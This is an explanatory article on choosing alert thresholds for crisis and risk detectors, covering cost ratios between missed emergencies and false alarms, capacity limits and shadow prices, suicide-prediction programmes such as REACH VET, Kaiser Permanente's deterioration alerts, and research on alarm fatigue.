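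If the model wrongly flagged 5% of the patients who would not attempt suicide, it needed to catch at least 17% of those who would to justify the calls, and 36% to justify the therapy. At those rates, the calls could break even with a precision of only 0.8%, or about 125 false alarms for each true one, and the therapy with 1.7%, or about 60. These are averages over everyone flagged, so a programme that only just met them would include many low-risk patients whose treatment cost more than its benefit was worth.

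Three existing models caught 26%, 33% and 48% of attempts at that false-alarm rate. All three were accurate enough for the calls, and one was accurate enough for the therapy. The researchers compared the models' low precision with accepted medical practice. US guidelines recommend blood thinners for some heart patients whose yearly risk of stroke is between 0.6% and 2%.

The result depends heavily on how well the treatment works. Halving the assumed effect of the calls doubled the required precision to 1.6%. Ross and colleagues took their effect sizes largely from people who had sought emergency help, often after an attempt, and they warned that nobody had shown the same benefit in outpatients identified by a model. They also left out possible harms, such as stigma.

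A large trial published the following year supported that warning. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, in *Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training*, randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts to one of two outreach programmes or to usual care. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that care management did not reduce self-harm, and that patients offered the online skills training harmed themselves more often than those in usual care. Both programmes differed from those Ross and colleagues had simulated. But if a response has no benefit, *B* is zero, the threshold rises to 100%, and no detector is accurate enough to justify the response.

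Later work disagrees about whether to use such models. The review *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic evaluation in England of OxMIS, a tool for people with severe mental illness. The evaluation projected that extra care for patients whose risk exceeded 1% would save money and slightly improve health. But *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* reports that guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using risk assessments to predict suicide, because so few patients rated high-risk die by suicide. Low precision alone can't settle this, since 1% may be enough when the response is cheap and effective, while even 20% may be too low when the response does harm.

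### How one company chose its ratio

Cerebral, a US online mental-health company, had to set a threshold for escalating messages from its patients. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's detector. A filter of 275 words and phrases picked out possible crises, and a statistical model then scored those messages and sent the most likely ones to crisis specialists.

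To weigh missed crises against false alarms, the team asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many harmless messages they would review by hand to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, the group settled on a ratio of 20 to 1. The formula then gives a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%.

The question covered only the specialists' time. That may be defensible at Cerebral, where a false alarm usually meant that a specialist read a patient's message and moved on. But no patients took part, and nobody asked about unwanted calls or lost trust. The answers must also have depended on how busy the six people were, since someone with an empty queue can accept more false alarms than someone with 50 messages waiting.

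The paper lists a threshold of 1% for the model, which would imply a ratio of 99 if the scores were calibrated, but they weren't in the first test. The developers had enriched their data until 32% of messages were crises, compared with about 0.5% in live use. They chose the threshold that minimized total cost in their data, and that threshold can differ from 4.8% when calibration is poor. They accepted the inflated scores because these would cause extra false alarms, the error they minded less.

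Even so, the published figures are inconsistent. Half of the harmless messages in the live month scored above 1.9%, so a 1% threshold should have flagged most of those that reached the model, but the reported alert rate for them was only 3%. It is therefore unclear which ratio Cerebral's system applied in practice.

In live use in October 2022, the model caught 97.5% of the crises that reached it, and 66% of its alerts were correct. Specialists saw about one false alarm for every two crises, far fewer than the 20 they had said they would accept. The paper gives both 4 and 28 as the number of crises that the word filter discarded. With the higher count, the whole system caught about 93%. Specialists dealt with flagged messages in a median of 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day, compared with an average of more than nine hours before the system existed. The study had no control group, so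 other changes at the company may have contributed.

Newer detectors, such as the Verily filter, make the ratio easier to choose because they raise fewer false alarms for each additional emergency they catch, but someone still has to choose it.

### Who should choose the ratio

If nobody decides how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm, the method used to find the "optimal" threshold sets that ratio implicitly. Engineers often pick the threshold with the fewest total errors, which treats the two as equally bad. For the chatbot, that threshold would send 51 alerts a day and catch 41 emergencies. Another common method maximises the sum of sensitivity and the share of ordinary cases left alone. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that this implicitly sets the probability threshold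 at the base rate. For the chatbot, that would mean treating a missed emergency as 999 times as bad as a false alarm and sending about 4,100 alerts a day.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should come from medical judgement, but doctors' judgements differ widely. Among clinicians from several countries, the threshold for extensive surgery on an ovarian tumour ranged from a 5% to a 40% chance of cancer. A doctor who operates at 5% is treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary extensive operation, while one who waits until 40% is treating it as 1.5 times as bad. Wynants and colleagues add that doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently and that patients' views ultimately matter more.

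Whether follow-up is worth its cost also depends on whose costs are counted. In Ross and colleagues' simulation of a model that caught 25% of attempts, the follow-up calls cost $107,000 per quality-adjusted life year when only health-care spending was counted. Including patients' time and lost productivity reduced the figure to $57,000. A hospital and a government could therefore reasonably reach different decisions about the same model.

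A chatbot company is in a poor position to set the threshold alone. It has a reason to send few alerts because it pays the reviewers, and a reason to send many because it may be sued if it misses an emergency and the user dies. It bears almost none of the harm when police arrive at the home of someone who was safe. Reviewers know how false alarms affect their work but seldom learn what happened to the user. Users bear the harm of both errors, since any of them could be missed in an emergency or wrongly reported.

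Each user could set a personal threshold, much as patients and doctors can agree on one before a planned operation. A company would have to ask in advance, because someone in a suicidal crisis may reject help that they would have wanted a week earlier. Most people would probably never change the default, so someone still has to choose it. The strongest case is for a panel of users that includes people who have lived through a crisis and people who have had an unwanted intervention, with reviewers supplying the facts about time and consequences. The panel wouldn't need to agree on an exact figure, since moderate errors in *R* do little harm.

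### The objection that nobody can price a life

Every threshold implies a ratio, although some people refuse to name one because they think it is wrong to weigh a life against a reviewer's time. The chatbot's thresholds of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 imply ratios of about 416, 72 and 13. The medical triage chatbot's emergency threshold of 0.11 would imply a ratio of about 8 if its scores were true probabilities. Someone who considered a missed emergency infinitely worse than a false alarm would have to escalate all 100,000 conversations every day, and then nobody would reach the 100 people in danger in time.

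The ratio compares the harm of a missed emergency with the harm of a false alarm, so neither needs a price in money. A false alarm can cause injury or death, or make someone else in danger wait longer. Ross and colleagues used dollars because they wanted to know what a health system should buy.

The reply is a strong answer to people who want a threshold without a ratio, but it doesn't prove that every threshold reflects a considered judgement about what lives are worth. A company with four reviewers may choose a threshold of 3.0 because the reviewers can't open more alerts, and it would be unfair to conclude that the company considers an emergency only 13 times as bad as a false alarm. A company also can't use a ratio to decide whether it may read private conversations or send police to an adult who has refused help. It can rule out some responses on principle and still need a ratio for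 those it allows.

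## Setting the threshold when capacity is fixed

With a cost ratio of 49, the chatbot company should escalate every conversation that has at least a 2% chance of being an emergency, which corresponds to a score of 2.61 or more. About 530 conversations a day reach that score, but the four reviewers can handle only 300 with an acceptable wait. Until the company hires more reviewers, it needs a rule for choosing which 300 conversations to review.

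If the company left the threshold at 2.61 and reviewers opened alerts in order of arrival, the backlog would grow by almost 150 a day. Even working without a pause, the reviewers can finish only 384 cases a day, and after a week a new alert would wait more than two and a half days. If the company instead discarded the alerts reviewers couldn't get to, and they opened 300 of the 530 without regard to score, they would reach only about 46 emergencies, compared with about 75 if they opened the 300 with the highest scores.

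### Ranking cases and finding the shadow price

Escalating a case with probability *p* of being an emergency brings an expected gain of

gain = p × B − (1 − p) × C

where *B* is the benefit of escalating a real emergency and *C* the harm of a false alarm. If every case takes the same time to review, the company should rank cases by this gain and escalate from the top until the slots run out or the gains fall below zero.

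Reviewers achieve the highest total gain by opening the cases with the largest gains. If they opened a case with a gain of 1 and left one with a gain of 3 unopened, swapping the two would add 2 to the total without using another slot. Once no such swap remains, the total is as high as possible.

The gain from the next case in the ranking, the one that just misses a place, is the shadow price of capacity. It is the benefit that one more review slot would bring. Writing it as *λ*, the rule becomes:

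escalate when p × B − (1 − p) × C ≥ λ

or, solved for the probability,

escalate when p ≥ (C + λ) / (B + C)

If there are enough reviewers for every worthwhile case, *λ* is zero and the rule reduces to the earlier formula, 1 / (1 + R).

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves a more general version for any number of humans and AI models, each of which handles a fixed share of the tasks. The best policy subtracts each agent's shadow price from its expected performance on a task and gives the task to the agent with the highest result. If one of two agents is at least as good as the other at every task, it should take the tasks where its advantage is largest until its share is full.

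Wu and colleagues require every agent to take exactly its share, whereas the chatbot's limit of 300 escalations is a maximum. If only 200 conversations are worth escalating on a quiet day, the reviewers should open only those 200.

### The chatbot's threshold at 300 alerts

With the threshold set at a score of 2.84, about 225 ordinary conversations and 75 emergencies reach it each day, which fills the 300 slots. A conversation with exactly that score has about a 4.3% chance of being an emergency.

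Measured in units of the harm from one false alarm, *C* is 1 and *B* is 49. The gain from a borderline case is 0.0434 × 49 − 0.9566, or about 1.2, so one more review slot a day is worth about as much as avoiding 1.2 false alarms. The table repeats the calculation for other limits and adds the waits from the Erlang C formula.

| Alerts a day | Score threshold | Probability threshold | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Value of one more slot | Mean wait |
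|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 2.93 | 5.9% | 72 | 168 | 1.9 | 3 minutes |
| 300 | 2.84 | 4.3% | 75 | 225 | 1.2 | 10 minutes |
| 360 | 2.77 | 3.4% | 77 | 283 | 0.7 | 52 minutes |
| 530 (no limit) | 2.61 | 2.0% | 81 | 450 | 0 | grows without end |

The shadow price falls as capacity grows, because each added slot goes to an alert less likely to be an emergency. It is still positive at 360 alerts, but that alone doesn't justify opening that many, because the shadow price excludes the delay that each additional case imposes on the others. Going from 300 to 360 alerts catches about two more emergencies a day and adds 58 false alarms, for a net gain equivalent to catching about one emergency. It also lengthens the average wait by 42 minutes. If that delay reduced the benefit of reaching someone in danger by more than about 1.5%, the 60 extra alerts would do more harm than good.

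The choice between 240 and 300 is closer. The higher limit gains the equivalent of almost two emergencies a day and adds 7 minutes to the average wait, so it is better unless the extra wait reduces the benefit by more than about 2.6%. It probably doesn't for users who mention suicidal thoughts without a plan, but it might for someone who has just taken an overdose.

### When probability alone gives the wrong order

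If all emergencies are equally serious and a response helps equally in each, the gain from responding rises steadily with the probability of an emergency, so the company can rank cases by probability alone. It needs calibrated scores only to work out the shadow price or to find out how many cases it would escalate with more staff.

Differences in severity can put a less likely emergency ahead of a more likely one. Suppose one conversation has a 10% chance of being an emergency where a response would bring a benefit of 20, and another has a 4% chance of being an overdose in progress, where the benefit would be 98. The first has an expected gain of 1.1 and the second almost 3, so the reviewer should start with the second.

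Treatability, or how much an alert would help, also matters. A person may be in great danger but gain little from an alert because a crisis team is already with them or the company has no way to contact them. A high-risk case with no useful response therefore belongs low in the ranking. *Targeting resources efficiently and justifiably by combining causal machine learning and theory* presents a method for estimating how much each person or group would benefit from an intervention, and reports that allocating by those estimates produces more benefit from the same resources.

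Estimating benefit is harder than estimating risk, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without help. If a company has no trial or good natural comparison, it would do better to sort users into a few broad classes of severity than to give each one a precise benefit score.

When cases differ in length, the company should also take handling time into account and rank them by gain per minute. A conversation with a 10% chance of being an emergency has a gain of 4.0 at the chatbot's usual cost ratio, but if it needs an hour, it fills four 15-minute slots and gains only 1.0 per slot. A 6% case that needs one slot gains 2.0, so it comes first. This rule favours people whose problems are quick to handle, and a company might reasonably limit that effect, for instance by reserving some hours for long cases.

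### Counting reviewers' time once

The chatbot company's false-alarm cost is equal to two wasted reviews, and half of that is the reviewer's time. Including this time was reasonable while the company assumed it could always find a reviewer. With a fixed team, the reviewers are on duty anyway, so the cost of their time is the other alert they can't open, which the shadow price already measures.

If the company leaves reviewers' time out of the false-alarm cost, one more slot is worth 98 × 0.0434 − 1 × 0.9566, or about 3.3 wasted reviews. If it includes the time, the slot is worth about 2.3, which is the same as the 1.2 false-alarm costs in the table. Both methods give the same threshold for 300 alerts, as long as the company uses one consistently.

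A planner who used a shadow price of 3.3 and also kept the wasted review in the false-alarm cost would count the same minutes twice and set the threshold at 5.3%. Only about 260 alerts a day would reach it, so 40 slots would go unused and the reviewers would miss about two more emergencies.

The same error can distort hiring. Someone who subtracts the reviewer's wages from the lower value of 2.3 has deducted the reviewer's time twice, and will conclude too early that the team is large enough. When deciding whether to hire, the company should compare the full 3.3 with the cost of another slot.

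### Net benefit when staff are limited

Ordinary net benefit is calculated as if somebody acts on every alert. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) defines *realized* net benefit as the part achievable with the resources available, and gives formulas for it. One of its four case studies is a hypothetical model that recommends patients for intensive care in a hospital with three free beds. A fourth patient above the threshold counts towards the model's ordinary net benefit but can't get a bed.

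If reviewers could open every alert, the chatbot's threshold of 2.61 would have a net benefit of about 72 a day. If they opened only 300 of those alerts at random, the net benefit would be about 41. Raising the threshold to 2.84 would leave them the highest-scoring alerts and a net benefit of about 70. The shortage of reviewers therefore reduces the net benefit by about 31 if they choose alerts at random, but by only about 2 if they open the highest-scoring ones.

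The loss is small because the chatbot's detector ranks cases very well, and most of the alerts it drops are false. A weaker detector would lose more. Singh and colleagues recommend calculating the effect of a constraint before deploying a model. A hospital could then avoid projects in which the constraint would matter most, or look for ways around it, such as converting other beds for intensive care. Similarly, a chatbot company might train some billing staff to take alerts in an emergency.

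Detectors can also be compared fairly at a fixed workload. The top 300 alerts from the improved detector considered earlier would contain 95 emergencies, compared with 75 for the present detector. Hiring enough reviewers to open all 530 of the present detector's alerts would raise its total only to 81. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* found a similar advantage for better ranking in a simulated programme to prevent hospital readmissions. With the stronger of two models, staff saw roughly the same number of patients but anticipated many more readmissions, and the hospital saved more money.

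### Kaiser Permanente's deterioration alerts

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, set a threshold based on workload and then studied patient outcomes. Its Advance Alert Monitor estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die there or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours.

In a pilot at two hospitals that began in November 2013, the system alerted staff when a patient's risk of deterioration reached 8%. The hospitals agreed on that threshold before the launch (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016, *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice*). At 8%, staff evaluated 10 to 12 patients for each one who deteriorated, which clinicians considered an acceptable workload. The alerts caught 25% of deteriorations. One working group dealt only with the threshold and the work it would create. For two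 weeks before the launch, programmers phoned selected doctors with the alerts so they could see which patients would trigger them.

The alerts come hours in advance, so staff could respond to cardiac arrests and ordinary calls for urgent help first. A team can accept more alerts when each one can safely wait.

*Development and validation of an electronic medical record-based alert score* (Kipnis, Turk and colleagues, 2016) compared Kaiser's score with two other warning scores at the same workload of one alert a day for every 35 patients. Kaiser's score detected 49% of deteriorations, and the others detected 44% and 40%. A hospital with 350 patients would get about ten alerts a day from any of the three, so the comparison shows what it would gain by switching.

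Kaiser then changed who received the alerts. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* describes how Kaiser removed the scores from ward staff's screens and had nurses monitor them remotely. A remote nurse read the patient's chart and called a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who examined the patient and contacted the doctor. The threshold stayed at 8%, but the system calculated scores every hour instead of every six hours. Kaiser also added staff. After the pilot, the plan for the other 19 hospitals included a formal budget request for rapid-response teams, whose nurses had no regular patients of their own.

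Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the expansion to those 19 hospitals, which switched on the system one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient reached the threshold before the hospital had the system. After adjustment for severity of illness and other differences, patients in the first group were 16% less likely to die within 30 days (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The researchers estimated that the programme prevented 520 deaths a year (range 209 to 831).

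They also checked whether responding to alerts had harmed the other patients, which few evaluations of alarms do. Among patients who never reached the threshold, deaths within 30 days were 3% lower after the launch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These patients left hospital very slightly later. If alerts drew nurses away from them, the effect on survival was too small to detect, perhaps because the hospitals had hired people for the extra work.

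The study can't separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the staff. Kaiser did not randomly assign patients to the system, and Escobar and colleagues found no consistent changes in treatment that would explain the lower death rate, so they could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture. They also warn that many hospitals could not afford the remote nurses, whose cost Kaiser spreads over 21 sites. The results are good evidence for an alert system with enough responders, but much weaker evidence for adding alerts to a ward that has no staff to spare.

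### REACH VET and the top 0.1%

The US Veterans Health Administration fixes the number of alerts directly. Since 2017 its suicide-prevention programme, REACH VET, has ranked patients by predicted suicide risk every month and flagged the top 0.1% at each facility. That was about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. A coordinator assigns each patient to a clinician, who reviews their care and contacts them.

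GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022) found that the monthly lists of flagged veterans at seven facilities ranged from 16 to 46 names. Even with lists this short, clinicians needed time to catch up. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports that clinicians attempted to contact 43% of flagged veterans in March 2017 and 86% in December 2018. By June 2022 the figure was 99%.

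A fixed share makes the workload predictable, but the risk at the cut-off varies between facilities. A veteran may make the list at one facility but not at another where more patients are at high risk. A single national cut-off would identify more of the veterans at greatest risk for the same total number of alerts, but it would send the most work to the facilities with the most high-risk patients, whether or not they had the staff for it. Under the constrained rule, each facility has its own shadow price, and extra clinicians would do the most good where it is highest.

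McCarthy and colleagues used the cut-off to test the programme. They compared the change in outcomes for veterans in the top 0.1% with the change for those between the top 0.1% and 0.3%, then compared that difference with the same difference before the programme existed. Flagged veterans completed more appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were 5% less likely to have a documented suicide attempt. The researchers found no effect on deaths.

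A longer follow-up also found no clear reduction in suicide. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, estimated that suicide over 24 months was 8% lower with the programme, but the confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients, so a useful effect remains possible. There is better evidence that staff can keep up with the programme than that it saves lives.

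One reason may be that the people at highest risk are often not the ones who would benefit most. GAO found that 72% of REACH VET's identifications were of veterans it had identified more than once, and officials at all seven facilities said that most people on their lists were already in care. VA's internal evaluations suggested that the model may mainly identify patients who already receive the agency's most intensive mental-health treatment. Officials therefore proposed a pilot that would direct outreach to high-risk veterans who showed signs of dropping out of care. However, 76% of the veterans identified had no earlier high-risk flag in their records, so the list did not simply duplicate clinicians' existing flags.

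The agency has since replaced the model with REACH VET 2.0, which McCarthy's slides, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, date to June 2025. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes how the new model was developed from the records of more than 7 million veterans, with 650 predictors, up from 61. It now includes military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, and no longer uses race or ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). When a programme flags a fixed share of patients, such changes can't add anyone to the list without removing someone else.

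### Does a capacity limit hide unmet need?

When a service sets its threshold to fit its staff, it looks adequate however few staff it has. At 300 alerts a day, the chatbot's reviewers open everything they receive, and the average wait is 10 minutes. If the company cut one of the four posts and lowered the limit to 225 alerts a day, the remaining three would still open everything, with an average wait of 14 minutes. But reviewers would not see about four more people in danger each day, because those people's alerts would never enter the queue.

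The problem gets worse when emergencies become more common. If they doubled to 200 a day and the company kept alerts at 300, it would have to raise the score threshold to 2.95, where the chance of an emergency would now be almost 12%. A user with a 10% chance of being in an emergency would get no human attention, although reviewers would have reached that user the day before.

*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* (2025) found that the REACH VET model missed 98.1% of suicide deaths among the agency's patients. The 0.1% of patients above the model's cut-off accounted for 1.9% of deaths, 19 times the share expected by chance, but a list that short can't contain most of the people who will die. Risk also doesn't drop sharply at the cut-off. In the evaluation by McCarthy and colleagues, 0.28% of flagged veterans died by suicide within six months, compared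 with 0.16% of those in the group just below. GAO reports that the agency acknowledges in its own strategy that outreach to such small numbers cannot significantly reduce the overall suicide rate.

The best reply is to publish both the threshold the company uses and the one it would use with enough staff. For the chatbot these are 4.3% and 2%. About 230 conversations a day fall between them, and six or seven are emergencies. The company can check that estimate by having reviewers read a random sample of those conversations. With seven reviewers on duty instead of four, it could open all 530 alerts with an average wait of about 5 minutes, but it would need about 17 more employees. A manager or regulator could then decide whether catching six or seven more emergencies a day justifies the expense, or whether the money would do more good if spent on the detector.

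This works only if the company chooses its cost ratio before it looks at its capacity. If it declared a ratio of 22 instead of 49, the threshold with enough staff would also be 4.3%, and the gap would disappear from the published figures even though the company had hired no one. A company may also fear that publishing the gap would give lawyers evidence that it knew about emergencies it wasn't opening. It is therefore safer if the panel of users and reviewers that sets the ratio also sets the second threshold, and a regulator requires both.

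Publishing the gap doesn't guarantee funding to close it. Kaiser's pilot did lead to a budget request for responders. But in the veterans' system, GAO warned in 2021 that the staffing benchmark for suicide-prevention teams didn't include the work that new initiatives added, which could leave facilities unable to meet veterans' needs. That benchmark was based on the number of patients, so it wouldn't change when a new model added names to a list, whereas one based on the shadow price would rise with the need for more staff.

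## Allowing for responders who stop trusting alarms

The chatbot company would need seven reviewers on duty to open all 530 alerts a day, and even then it would help people in danger only if those reviewers responded well. Someone who has opened many false alarms in a row may rush through the next conversation, put it off or dismiss it after a glance, and hospital staff sometimes switch an alarm off. If this alarm fatigue is strong enough, lowering the threshold means that reviewers see more emergencies but fewer people get help.

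### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means attending to something else while it is silent. A nurse complies with a monitor by going to the bedside when it beeps, and relies on it by staying with another patient because it is quiet. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed emergencies should reduce only reliance.

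Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for system failures, which occurred in 40 of 80 short trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

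Students with the perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds on average to report a failure, and students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took 1.69 seconds after a true alarm. They still reported 93% of the failures, so the false alarms mainly delayed their responses, probably because they checked the gauge before believing the alarm. They also stopped trusting the alarm's silence, although it never missed a failure. In quiet periods they followed the target less accurately than students with no alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Missed failures reduced students' reliance on the alarm's silence but not their compliance when it sounded.

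Dixon and colleagues' conclusion that false alarms do more harm than misses doesn't carry over to the chatbot. The students could see the gauge, and they caught 95% of the failures that the miss-prone alarm let through, but nobody reads the chatbot conversations that trigger no alert, so nobody catches the detector's misses. The slower response to true alarms is more relevant. It appeared even though 56% of the alarms in that group were true, compared with 15% of the chatbot's alerts at a threshold of 2.61.

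### How often people respond

When people can choose whether to answer an alarm, most answer a share of alarms roughly equal to the share that are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found this pattern, known as probability matching, in about 90% of their participants. The rest answered either all the alarms or none.

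Probability matching is a poor strategy. If an alert with a 15% chance of being real is worth opening once, it is worth opening every time. At the chatbot's cost ratio of 49, any alert with more than a 2% chance of being real is worth opening. Reviewers who opened 15% of the 530 alerts, without knowing which were real, would reach about 12 of the 81 people in danger. The company's reviewers would do much better, because opening alerts is their job and they can see each alert's score. But a nurse or police dispatcher with other urgent work has more freedom to ignore an alarm.

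In a laboratory experiment reported in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) varied the share of warnings that were true. People responded slowly, or not at all, when that share was low.

A detector can also be so unreliable that people would do better without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed the research in *Is There a Magic Number 7 (to the Minus 1)?*, whose title refers to a break-even reliability of about 0.7. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, put the figure at around 0.75 and add that people may keep relying on a detector below this level even when they would perform better without it.

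Reliability in these studies is the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, which differs from precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. At a threshold of 2.61, the chatbot's detector correctly classifies 99.5% of conversations, but 85% of its alerts are false. It would easily pass the 0.75 test, yet reviewers might still come to distrust it. The break-even figure also depends on how well people do unaided, which here would mean reading 100,000 conversations a day, more than any team could manage.

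### Alarms in intensive care

Intensive-care nurses work with far more false alarms than the students did. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2.56 million alarms that month. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

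Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat registered weakly on most of the monitor's leads, accounted for 45% of the alarms they checked. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too.

Many true alarms needed no treatment either. Monitors sounded 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, only 12 of these alarms were for true episodes lasting at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 episodes, which occurred in six patients, were life-threatening. A nurse who assumed that the next alarm of this kind needed no treatment would have been right more than 99% of the time.

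Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them, so their figures show the conditions for fatigue rather than its effects. To illustrate the effects, they cite a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one working on the unit could remember hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, though a single case can't show how often this happens. The paper also describes staff who silence alarms from the central station without checking the patient, or disable them permanently. Disabling an alarm is the most dangerous response because it also hides every later emergency of the same kind.

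Staff could have fixed the causes of many of the false alarms. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off more than 30,000 alarms in six days, about half of them because the patient's heart rate hovered just above the default limit of 130 beats a minute. Drew and colleagues suggest that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and silenced the alarm for the known condition.

A chatbot company may have similar cases, such as a novelist who spends a week drafting a suicide scene and could trigger dozens of alerts. If the system showed reviewers that a colleague had already read the conversation, and sent a new alert only when something changed, the company could remove many false alarms without raising the threshold for everyone else. The company shouldn't mute the novelist's account completely, because the novelist could still have a real crisis.

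### Where the effect is weak or absent

Air traffic controllers also receive many false alarms. Their software warns them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of these alerts were a nuisance at US facilities handling aircraft en route between airports.

In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed radar tracks around 495 alerts for signs that controllers had stopped responding. By their own definition, 45% of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses were slower. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before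 the alert sounded. A conference paper on almost the same number of alerts, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), reports that the data came from five facilities, so the analysis could have missed a modest effect.

Controllers watch the traffic themselves, so they can usually judge an alert from what they already know, and ignoring a false one is the right response. The students in the laboratory had to work out a reading from an awkward gauge while doing another task.

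Response times also depend on an alarm's severity. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, collected 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% signalled technical faults, such as a loose sensor. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms in an hour was associated with an increase in response time of less than 1 second for the severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the others.

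These departments use a different sound for each level of severity. This simple form of graded alert may help staff protect the most urgent cases from delay. But the researchers couldn't tell which alarms were true. Hours with many alarms probably also have many sick patients, so ordinary workload could explain some of the delay. In interviews, some staff believed that frequent alarms slowed their response to abnormal vital signs, while others thought colleagues still reacted quickly to severe alarms.

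The size of the effect in hospitals is therefore uncertain. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers generally accept that more alarms cause more fatigue, but lack evidence on how strong the link is and have not agreed on how to measure fatigue. Low precision doesn't always ruin an alert system. Most of Kaiser Permanente's alerts were false, and the death rate still fell, though Kaiser had nurses dedicated to handling the alerts.

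Fatigue seems most likely when few alarms are real, checking each one takes effort, and the responder has other work and no independent view of the case. The chatbot's reviewers meet some of these conditions, since each review takes 15 minutes and they know nothing about the user beyond the conversation. But alerts are their only work, and with seven reviewers on duty, each would open about 25 alerts in an eight-hour shift, four of them real. They would therefore see real cases, which remind them why the alerts matter, much more regularly than nurses do with the ventricular tachycardia alarm. The company should probably worry more about reviewers reading hurriedly than about alerts nobody opens.

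### Trials that removed alarms

If alarms do little good, a hospital should be able to remove some without harming patients. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, tested this on 18 wards in Melbourne. The wards used pressure pads that sound an alarm when a patient at risk of falling gets up from a bed or chair. All the wards began with their usual alarms. The researchers randomly chose when each pair of wards would change and whether it would use fewer alarms or none.

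Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians from the hospitals decided that 2 extra falls for every 1,000 days of patient care would be too many. The wards averaged about 10 falls over the same number of days. The limit represented how many falls the alarms would need to prevent to justify their expense, the staff time they took and the sleep they disturbed.

| Change from usual alarm use | Estimated extra falls per 1,000 patient days | 95% confidence interval | One-sided upper limit used for the test |
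|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 0.22 | −1.89 to 2.34 | 2.00 |
| Eliminated | 0.90 | −2.41 to 4.21 | 3.68 |

Reducing the alarms barely passed the test, and eliminating them did not pass. The trial also couldn't rule out a substantial increase in injuries on wards with fewer alarms, where the interval ran from 0.29 fewer injuries per 1,000 patient days to 1.64 more. Patients on wards that eliminated the alarms said alarms disturbed them less at night. Medication errors, which some researchers attribute partly to distraction, did not clearly change.

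Several wards didn't follow the plan. Wards assigned to eliminate alarms had none in use in only 29 of 45 monthly checks, which would tend to hide both benefits and harms. The trial also tested the whole chain from alarm to response, so it can't isolate the effect of fatigue. Pu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 52% of these alarms were false and staff took an average of 65 seconds to respond if no nurse was already in the room. A patient can fall in much less time than that, even when staff are attentive.

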